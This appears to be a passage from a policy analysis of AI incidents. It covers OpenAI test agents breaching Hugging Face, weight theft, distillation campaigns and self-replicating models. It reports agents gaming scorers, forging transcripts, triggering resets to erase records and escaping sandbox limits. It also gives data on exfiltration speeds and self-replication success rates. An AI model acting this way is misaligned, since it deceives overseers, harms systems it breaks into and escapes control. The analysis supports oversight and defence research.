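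The next victim may have more developers to suspect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Axios doesn't say when those intrusions happened or how long each went unnoticed, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's nine days. But they make it riskier to assume that two similar break-ins came from the same source. OpenAI had to clarify that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular were separate from this one (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). A victim that suspected three developers equally could still send its list of stolen credentials to all of them on the first day.

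### The alert of 27 June

A better chance to prevent the intrusion came two weeks before it. When the monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test. The agents were using the software service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. Although the responders knew the cause, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

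They had answered two of the three questions that must be settled to be confident of a breach, but misjudged the third, whether this behaviour was serious enough to count. That is hard to judge in a hacking test, because agents are supposed to attack things. OpenAI now says such behaviours "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and it is defining which ones require escalation.

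An unnecessary pause would have delayed a test. If a missed escape is assumed to be 20 times as harmful as that delay, pausing is justified when the probability of an escape exceeds 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. The probability was surely higher than that once agents were moving through the network without permission, so failing to pause was a mistake.

A pause alone might not have been enough. OpenAI suspended its cyber tests in early July, after the software service failed. Investigators found that someone or something had taken over the service. They blocked the flaw responsible and rebuilt the service. But the leaders of the response worked on the wrong problem during the pause, because they did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen agents using in late May and again in June. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

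OpenAI described these missed chances in two slightly different ways on the same day in August. Its technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have".

For the most severe alerts, the company now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, staff needed evidence to stop a test. Had the new rule applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the pause would have come by 12:33, about two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. Staff actually took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test.

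OpenAI also says that its present system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time under a 30-minute rule. The claim is plausible but somewhat flattering, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying this incident. An unfamiliar kind of escape would be harder to detect.

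### If the models had been Chinese

In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he writes.

He does not say how it would have unfolded, but the most obvious difference is that OpenAI identified itself. It had the logs, contacted the victim and went public the next day. A Chinese developer that found the same files would have had to consider American sanctions and what its own government wanted before contacting the victim. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September did not yet exist.

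Without that call, Hugging Face would have had only weak evidence: a network name and an account on an outside service. The agents launched their attack from the application of a Modal customer who had nothing to do with it, and somebody else could have routed an attack through a Chinese company's server in the same way. American officials might have remained only 50 or 60 per cent confident in their attribution for months. On the four-rung ladder, that would justify an inspection, which the Chinese government would have had to allow. Sanctions at that level of confidence would have had close to an even chance of hitting a company that was itself a victim.

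People were also drawing political lessons before they had the facts. On 21 July, ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) described the attacking model as unknown. In the same article, David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science advisers, argued that safety restrictions put American models at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. He was referring to the defence, because American commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack. They could not tell an investigator from an intruder, so the company used a Chinese model instead. If the logs had contained a Chinese network name, the discussion would probably have been much less abstract.

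"Crisis" may still be too strong a word. The damage was small, and the United States has blamed China for far larger data thefts without a breakdown in relations. The greater danger is probably a more destructive attack in which the evidence is equally poor and officials cannot tell an accident during testing from a deliberate operation.

Schneier also asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion. He compares the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control in 1988. Identifying whose agents were responsible did not settle who would be held legally accountable for them. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August, Axios reports, five weeks after the company acknowledged its part.

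### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders examine what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent AI evaluator, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises in late July and August. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, along with a copy of the main message board.

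OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, though OpenAI's version did not. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly a search for clues about how the scorer worked.

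In July, Hugging Face had instead inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers. A better account of the motive required another month and access to the agents' private reasoning. Governments deciding whether an intrusion was hostile would rarely have that extra time or that access.

The visits also show how much an inspection's findings depend on its length. OpenAI originally planned for two days, and at that stage the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. After they raised concerns about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided 1,196 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators revised their findings substantially each time. For most of the investigation they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' plan, and they learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.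 A treaty inspector with two days and a sample chosen by the company could have left with a seriously incomplete understanding of what happened.

Even the final version has large limits, which the team describes at length. The team covered little outside 7 to 13 July and could not question the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what the team published, though the team says it noted any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

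They needed that access because there was far too much material for three people to read. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they cannot rule it out. They had little choice but to use it, and future inspectors of a large agent incident will face the same difficulty unless they bring a capable model from another developer.

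Their remit did not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings, so the dates on which its staff noticed things and the reasons they gave for not acting come almost entirely from OpenAI's own account.

### When the evidence gets worse

The earlier calculations assumed that waiting is valuable because evidence accumulates. In this incident, some of the evidence disappeared or became less reliable as the days passed.

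Some evidence was lost during repairs. When OpenAI switched to a rebuilt software service on 6 July, it wiped the message board that agents had been using since May. Technical resets left small gaps in many of the transcripts, and some agents tried to trigger resets to remove records of what they had done. Hugging Face recovered records of many of the attackers' actions only because it retrieved logs from the hijacked Modal application while fighting the intrusion. Even the logs it had were hard to read. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out how the agents were encoding their traffic.

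More worryingly, agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and they shared it on the board. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they reviewed. The cases they found were all small tests and easy to spot, but they acknowledge that they could have missed better forgeries. In the cases they found, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer and never mentioned human investigators. By 13 July the agents had apparently not found a way to alter the record of what they had already done, though several had been trying.

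OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts that the outside investigators read, unless the graders and monitors use a different record.

There is no sign that the forgeries delayed attribution in July, since the connection came from matching credentials. They could delay it badly in another case. In the worked example, investigators whose findings were right two times in three needed 21 days on average to reach 95 per cent. Suppose the guilty party reverses 7 per cent of the findings that would have incriminated it, and the investigators do not know. The share of findings that point to a breach falls from 67 to 62 per cent, and the average time rises to 29 days. If the guilty party reverses half of them, only a third of findings point to a breach. That is exactly the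 share for an innocent company, and the investigators will almost never reach 95 per cent, however long they wait. (The real 7 per cent counts transcripts with any forged entry at all, so the share of forged evidence in July was far smaller.)

Investigators who expect this should copy the records at the first alarm, before anyone starts repairs. OpenAI did so on 5 July, when it preserved the old service's storage before replacing it, and it could later date the first message on the board to 12 May. Copying interrupts nobody's work and does little harm if the alarm is false, so it is one of the few steps a coalition could justify at almost any level of confidence. But copying requires access to the suspect's computers, which Hugging Face never had.

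## Theft of a model: copied weights and copied answers

A developer can't cancel stolen model weights the way Hugging Face could cancel the credentials that OpenAI's agents had stolen from it, because weights are files that work on any computers powerful enough to run them. The thief gets the model without paying to train it, and can run it without the safeguards that the developer applies to its public version. A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in, by sending the model millions of questions and training another model on the answers. That takes weeks or months, whereas a thief with a fast connection can copy the weights in an afternoon.

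### How long does a copy take?

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mentions "multi-terabyte" weights in its Risk Report of February 2026, so the table also gives times for a five-terabyte model.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | 1 terabyte | 5 terabytes |
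|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 463 days |

Cutting the connection before the copy is complete prevents most of the harm, because a model's calculations pass through all of its layers and a thief with half the weights has little that works. Containment fails permanently once the copy is complete, so its irreversibility time is the time the intruder needs to get in and find the files, plus the copying time.

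Stopping a copy in progress does not require attribution. The network's operator only has to notice the traffic and block it, and if the alarm is false, an engineer has to restart a file transfer. But even noticing and blocking the traffic can take too long. OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping their test on 19 July, and in that time a thief could copy almost 2.5 terabytes at 1 gigabit per second.

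A breach can take much longer to detect than to contain. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, a model closed to the general public. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the model had been reachable for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's second such report. The contractors never reached the weights. A thief with access to the weights could copy 15 terabytes in two weeks at 100 megabits per second. At 1 megabit per second, the thief could copy about 150 gigabytes, a small part of a large model.

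### Slowing the copy down

Developers can lengthen the irreversibility time by limiting how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025 as part of its stricter ASL-3 protections. They slow the theft of several terabytes of weights far more than the theft of something as small as a password. According to a passage reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic hoped to make the limits so tight that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

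A developer cannot seal every cluster, because some have to send responses to customers. A cluster that sends out a million tokens a second (tokens are fragments of words, about four characters each) produces about 32 megabits per second of legitimate traffic. A thief who could hide stolen data amounting to a tenth of that traffic would need 29 days to send out a terabyte. Thieves can also shrink the files by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This usually causes a modest loss of quality, but it cuts the copy to a quarter of its size, so a theft that would have taken 93 days takes 23.

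The limits also do not protect against people who can reach the hardware. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique of the company's safety policy, argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage has to cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all offer Claude through their cloud services. If an employee of one of them could copy the weights from inside a data centre, Anthropic's limits on its own network would not slow the theft.

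Foreign intelligence services are harder still to stop. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. It estimated that an amateur has a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's software, while the most capable states have a more than 80 per cent chance. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three, which leaves them vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states (ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises the report). According to Anthropic's own risk reports, its ASL-3 security standard is not meant to withstand state attackers who target the company specifically. ai.rud.is notes that, according to the August report, no leading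 developer meets the higher standard needed to withstand them.

Meeting it would take time and money. Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better, and has built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay. If nobody was going to try to steal the weights, the company lost at least six weeks. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up about 12 to 23 per cent of it if Chinese developers kept going at full speed.

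### What a thief still needs

Once a thief has a complete copy of the model, the loss of containment is permanent. Some of the harm comes later, because the thief still needs chips and software to run the model, and engineers who can make them work together.

The chips are the part that other governments can do most about. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips to train a leading model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a shortage would limit how many copies a thief could run at once. That would matter if the thief planned to serve millions of customers or automate a country's AI research, but much less if a group wanted to run a few copies to write malicious software.

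Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to export certain advanced chips to data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for most exports of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Because the rule applies whether or not anyone has stolen anything, it does not depend on attributing a theft in time, but it also continuously restricts buyers who have done nothing wrong.

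Delaying the use of a stolen model reduces some harms more than others. If the thief's country would have built an equally good model within a year, a year's delay removes most of the competitive advantage. But a model that can help make a weapon is still dangerous after a year. The victim can at least use the time to fix the software flaws the stolen model would be best at finding.

### Has anyone stolen the weights of a leading model?

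No such theft is publicly known. The Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, a Hebrew account of it. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That case did not concern a finished model's weights. The nearest precedent is a leak in March 2023. About a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and they have circulated ever since.

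The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. An intelligence service would keep quiet, and a developer that never noticed the copying could not report it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some state has stolen a leading model, and a 30 per cent chance that the public would know by now if it had. The lack of a public case then lowers the estimate only to about 15 per cent. A legal duty to report stolen weights would make the lack of a case stronger evidence, but only about thefts that the developer had detected.

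### Months to name an intruder

No weight theft is known, so the best guide to attribution time is the record of other intrusions. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research consortium, tracks who has publicly blamed whom, and when. Most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, according to EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, but some take 50 months or longer. Leaks from officials tend to come sooner, while formal government accusations and criminal charges tend to come later. Joint attributions by several states are exceptionally rare, which is a problem for any treaty that expects its members to agree on a culprit.

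EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, but four months is probably too optimistic as a typical figure for a ladder's upper rungs. The figure excludes incidents that nobody has attributed, and many of the recorded attributions are technical reports by security companies. A coalition might send a letter based on such a report, but it would want more evidence before imposing sanctions.

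Attribution took at least as long in two well-known cases. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017, disabled computers around the world within hours. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months later. In December 2020, investigators revealed that hackers had used software made by the company SolarWinds to enter government networks. US agencies called the operation "likely Russian in origin" three weeks later, then formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions in April 2021. That was four months after the discovery, but more than 15 months after the hackers first used the software, which EuRepoC dates to 2019.

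A company that runs the attacker's tools can identify the attacker faster. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign, and in November it publicly attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It had the hackers' instructions in its own records, much as OpenAI had its agents' files in July. An ordinary victim of weight theft would have only the traces left on its own network.

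Public dates overstate how long governments take to find out, since officials may know the answer for months before they announce it. But even if the true delay were half as long, attribution would rarely come in time to stop the copying. A one-terabyte copy would take four months only if the thief were limited to less than 0.8 megabits per second. Attribution can still help decide what to do about a thief who has the weights.

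### The slower way to copy a model

Training one model on the answers of another is called distillation. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times, reports that distillation is not illegal in itself and cannot reproduce everything the original model can do. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model on a huge scale, against its terms of use and often through fake accounts. Anthropic believes this can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not past them.

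The US government took about 21 months from the first known distillation campaigns to formally attribute them, in September 2026. In early 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it suspected of distillation (Moon, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic named three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and in April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies dated the activity to late 2024 at the latest and judged that it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" (NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S.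 AI Companies*, 2026).

The advisory cites billions of tokens and millions of requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more precise figures for Claude alone and attributes the campaigns to specific companies with "high confidence".

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
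| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six companies the agencies named immediately responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy rejected the accusations as a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry. In July, Chinese officials had told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no commitments, Khaleej Times reports.

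The advisory also contains a mistake that the accused could use. It lists the American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September, but R1 dates from early 2025. The agencies may have mixed up earlier and later campaigns, and Anthropic's figures support the wider accusation, but this is a poor way to present evidence that might one day justify sanctions.

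### When does copying answers become irreversible?

Nobody can take back an answer that a rival has saved. A partial set of answers is useful, unlike a partial set of weights, so the harm grows each day the copying continues, with no single deadline for preventing it. Stopping a campaign midway still denies the rival the remaining answers.

Distillation can progress quickly at first. Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and measurably improves the copier's model on dangerous skills, according to ai.rud.is. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 fake accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each exchange counted as a transcript, they would have reached 10,000 in about five minutes, while one average account would have needed about 12 days. A company that monitors accounts one at a time could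 therefore think it had more than a week when it had only minutes.

The harm is harder to reverse once the rival releases a new model. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using answers from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and by late July the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Kimi K3, Transformer reported. The advisory followed about seven weeks later. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, and once they do, the model can't be withdrawn, even if the developer is sanctioned or changes its mind.

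### Responses at each level of confidence

American companies and agencies now respond to distillation with something close to a confidence ladder, although no treaty set it up.

| Evidence | Response | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual activity | Identity check | A few minutes of a customer's time |
| Suspected distillation | Weaker answers, without telling the customer | Bad work that the customer cannot explain |
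| Confident link to a campaign | Blocked requests and banned accounts | Loss of the service |
| Attribution to a named company | Public accusation | Lost business and diplomatic friction |
| Attribution and a political decision | Sanctions | Lost trade and possible retaliation |

The lower rungs need little evidence, so they can be used while the signs are still ambiguous. Early signs include accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A small company that has just set up an automated agent could show the same signs. Suppose that one account in a thousand belongs to a distillation campaign, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of honest accounts. Out of 100,000 accounts, it flags 95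 that belong to a campaign and 999 honest ones. A flagged account therefore has less than a 9 per cent chance of belonging to a campaign, which is still more than enough to justify an identity check.

It is a weak basis for the next response the agencies recommend for suspected campaigns, which is to limit the depth of the model's reasoning or quietly switch the account to a less capable model. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, raises the problem of ordinary customers getting worse answers without being told. Unlike customers who lose their accounts, they may not realise that anything is wrong, so they don't complain and nobody corrects the mistake.

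Giving altered answers to a suspected copier can hurt innocent people even when the suspicion is correct. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests and showed its users the replies as if Kimi had written them, so any altered answers would have reached those users too.

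Bans are more transparent, but banning accounts one at a time works badly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, so that it can ban them together. Attribution therefore helps with containment here, unlike at Hugging Face, but the copying continues during the investigation, at up to 3 million exchanges a day. Bans also don't stop companies from buying saved conversations from resellers, as SenseTime did. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes this route as particularly hard to close.

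Sharing information between companies should shorten the investigations, because one campaign often spreads its requests over several developers' models. In April, the White House promised to help companies share this information, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

The main obstacle to sanctions is now uncertainty about whether the copying amounts to a breach, rather than about who did it. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" when distillation crossed the line into theft of intellectual property. The two governments disagree about where that line lies. However sure investigators are that a company did the copying, they will not have the confidence needed for sanctions if they are only 60 per cent sure that it amounts to a breach. A red line against fake accounts and stolen payment cards would be easier to enforce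 than one against distillation, because hardly anyone defends those methods as standard practice.

Political will can take even longer. In 2025 a US government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that cuts companies off from American technology. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had still not listed the company by June 2026 because the Trump administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with China. Distillation was not the only concern, since a US official had previously accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and trying to evade chip controls. For the timing condition, this means the evidence had met the committee's standard, but the response lag was at least several months and still growing.

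### Does late punishment deter?

Delay alone does not stop a penalty from deterring. A company that discounts future losses by 10 per cent a year treats a penalty two years away as equal to 83 per cent of the same penalty today. For a start-up that discounts by 50 per cent a year because it may not survive that long, the figure is 44 per cent.

The chance of being punished at all matters more. Suppose that copying a rival's model saves a company 100, and that it expects a one in four chance of sanctions after two years. At the 10 per cent discount rate, the sanctions must cost it more than 484 to make copying unprofitable on average. If the chance is one in twenty, they must cost more than 2,420, which may be more than the company is worth.

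So far, accusations without penalties have not stopped the campaigns. Anthropic publicly named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February 2026, and the White House followed in April. Moonshot then made 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, and DeepSeek made 12 million in two weeks of July. The campaigns might have been even larger without the accusations, but neither company behaved as if it feared the consequences. They had little reason to, because the United States added nobody to the blacklist between October 2025 and June 2026, the longest gap in more than a decade.

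Actual sanctions might work better. Moonshot has foreign customers to lose, and distillation is repeated, so punishing this year's campaign can still protect next year's models. Much of the harm is also financial, and a fine or a lost market can offset some of it. A policy that discouraged nine campaigns in ten would be a great success, even if it took two years to punish each offender. Transformer doubts how much sanctions would achieve, partly because nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own engineers. China has also threatened countermeasures, so sanctions would probably hurt the country imposing them too.

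The same policy would be far less reassuring against weight theft, even if it deterred nine thefts in ten. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the tenth theft might do nearly all the harm, and no later penalty would undo it. The most likely thief is also an intelligence service, which has no customers to lose and may work for a government already under heavy sanctions. Its expected gain rises as models become more capable, but the penalties other governments can impose don't increase with it. A stolen model might even make its new owner harder to punish, for example by helping it break into the systems of countries trying to penalize it.

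Success against distillation could make weight theft more likely. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report warns that weight theft becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways of getting at a model. A government that plans to punish distillation severely should therefore first make sure that developers have tightened limits on outgoing data.

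## AI systems that copy themselves

Models can also spread without being stolen. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without anyone's permission. A confidence ladder is hard to apply here because the number of copies can keep growing while investigators work.

To replicate, a system needs its own weights, or at least access to a model run by a company that could end that access. It also needs computers with enough memory, and either money to rent them or a way to break into other people's. Then it has to keep some copies running once people start shutting them down.

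### What current models can do

RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divided these needs into 20 families of tasks and tested each separately. In 15 of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model can meet that standard by succeeding in only one attempt in 14 on average. Models could already rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks or keep copies running for long. Another 2025 study, by Pan and colleagues, gave a fairly small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) direct access to a second computer, so it did not have to break in. The model copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts.

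*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) weighs these two studies and rates autonomous replication as "speculative". That rating now looks too cautious, because newer tests have combined the steps.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gave an agent a single instruction to break into a named server, find login details there and install a working copy of a model. The agent had to find the server's one planted flaw itself. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5 instead.

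| Model | Released | Working copies / attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 / 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 / 36 | 33% |

These figures exclude attempts in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, copied its own weights in 33 per cent of attempts. In a separate run, it started in Canada and installed itself on servers in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next server. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

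The servers were easy targets because they had no defences beyond the flawed application, they stored login details where real servers rarely do, and the agent knew which address to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with powerful enough chips is probably the main obstacle to self-copying outside the laboratory.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, tested a more varied network. The researchers built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, and used an open-weight model to plan its attacks. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. After a week, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network. Only the machines with suitable chips ran the model, which also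 planned attacks for copies on weaker devices. The worm also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, using published warnings about them.

Neither team's system had to pay for computers, because it hijacked them. Renting would slow replication considerably. A chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, so running 500 copies would cost $12,000 to $24,000 a day, and the payments would leave a record.

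Cheap household devices might provide computing power too. In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of small models on insecure internet-connected devices. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* reports that it ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. In a separate experiment on a virtual network, one model spread another to all eight available machines in four runs out of five. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Anthropic projected that these models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

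The AI Security Institute saw no model try to copy itself without being told to in its tests, even as success rates rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. But SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents that had to rewrite the same program in different languages ended up releasing self-copying malware against one another. Nobody had asked them to do this, though the malware was ordinary and did not copy Claude.

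Developers' rules cover this risk less than they used to. Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

### Copies inside an AI company

An agent working inside an AI company starts with most of what it needs to copy itself. Its weights are on the company's computers, and the company pays for the electricity.

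METR examined this possibility in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. It concluded that agents at these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A rogue deployment is a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The word "minimal" matters because starting a few unauthorised agents is much easier than keeping them running once the company begins to look for them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* recounts that, for this work, a security tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining that he was an evil Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment unnoticed. The Hugging Face intrusion came two months after METR's report.

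### When removal stops keeping up

The first unauthorised copy is rarely irreversible, because somebody can still delete it. Reversing the spread depends on defenders deleting copies faster than new ones appear.

Suppose that copies double every four days and that defenders, once they start, remove 100 a day. Each existing copy then produces about 0.17 new copies a day. Defenders can shrink a population of 400, which adds about 69 copies a day, but not one of 800, which adds about 139. The break-even point is 577 copies.

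For a doubling time of d days and k removals a day, the general formula is

break-even population = k × d / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × k × d

One copy grows to that population in d × log₂(1.44 × k × d) days. If the red line is meant to stop the spread, this is the irreversibility time, and removal has to begin within it.

A small delay near the deadline can determine whether the defenders remove every copy. If they start on day 36, they face 512 copies and remove the last one about 13 days later. If they start on day 38, they face 724, and 13 days later there are nearly 2,000.

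The deadline depends heavily on how fast the copies double. The table keeps removals at 100 a day.

| Doubling time | Break-even population | Time to reach it from one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 1,154 | 81 days |
| 4 days | 577 | 37 days |
| 2 days | 289 | 16 days |
| 1 day | 144 | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 6 | 2.6 hours |

Halving the doubling time cuts the deadline by more than half, because the break-even population falls as well. Hiring more defenders has a smaller effect. With a four-day doubling time, ten times as many removals a day would move the deadline only from day 37 to day 50.

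Estimates of the doubling time range from under an hour to days. Anthropic thinks a system spreading through household devices might take days to double, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. The Toronto worm doubled every 38 hours on average over its week, although it must have slowed as it ran out of machines. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that a simulator built by Palisade Research, the group behind the chain of four servers, produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, a doubling every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit on speed, because the simulator assumes an endless supply of weakly defended targets.

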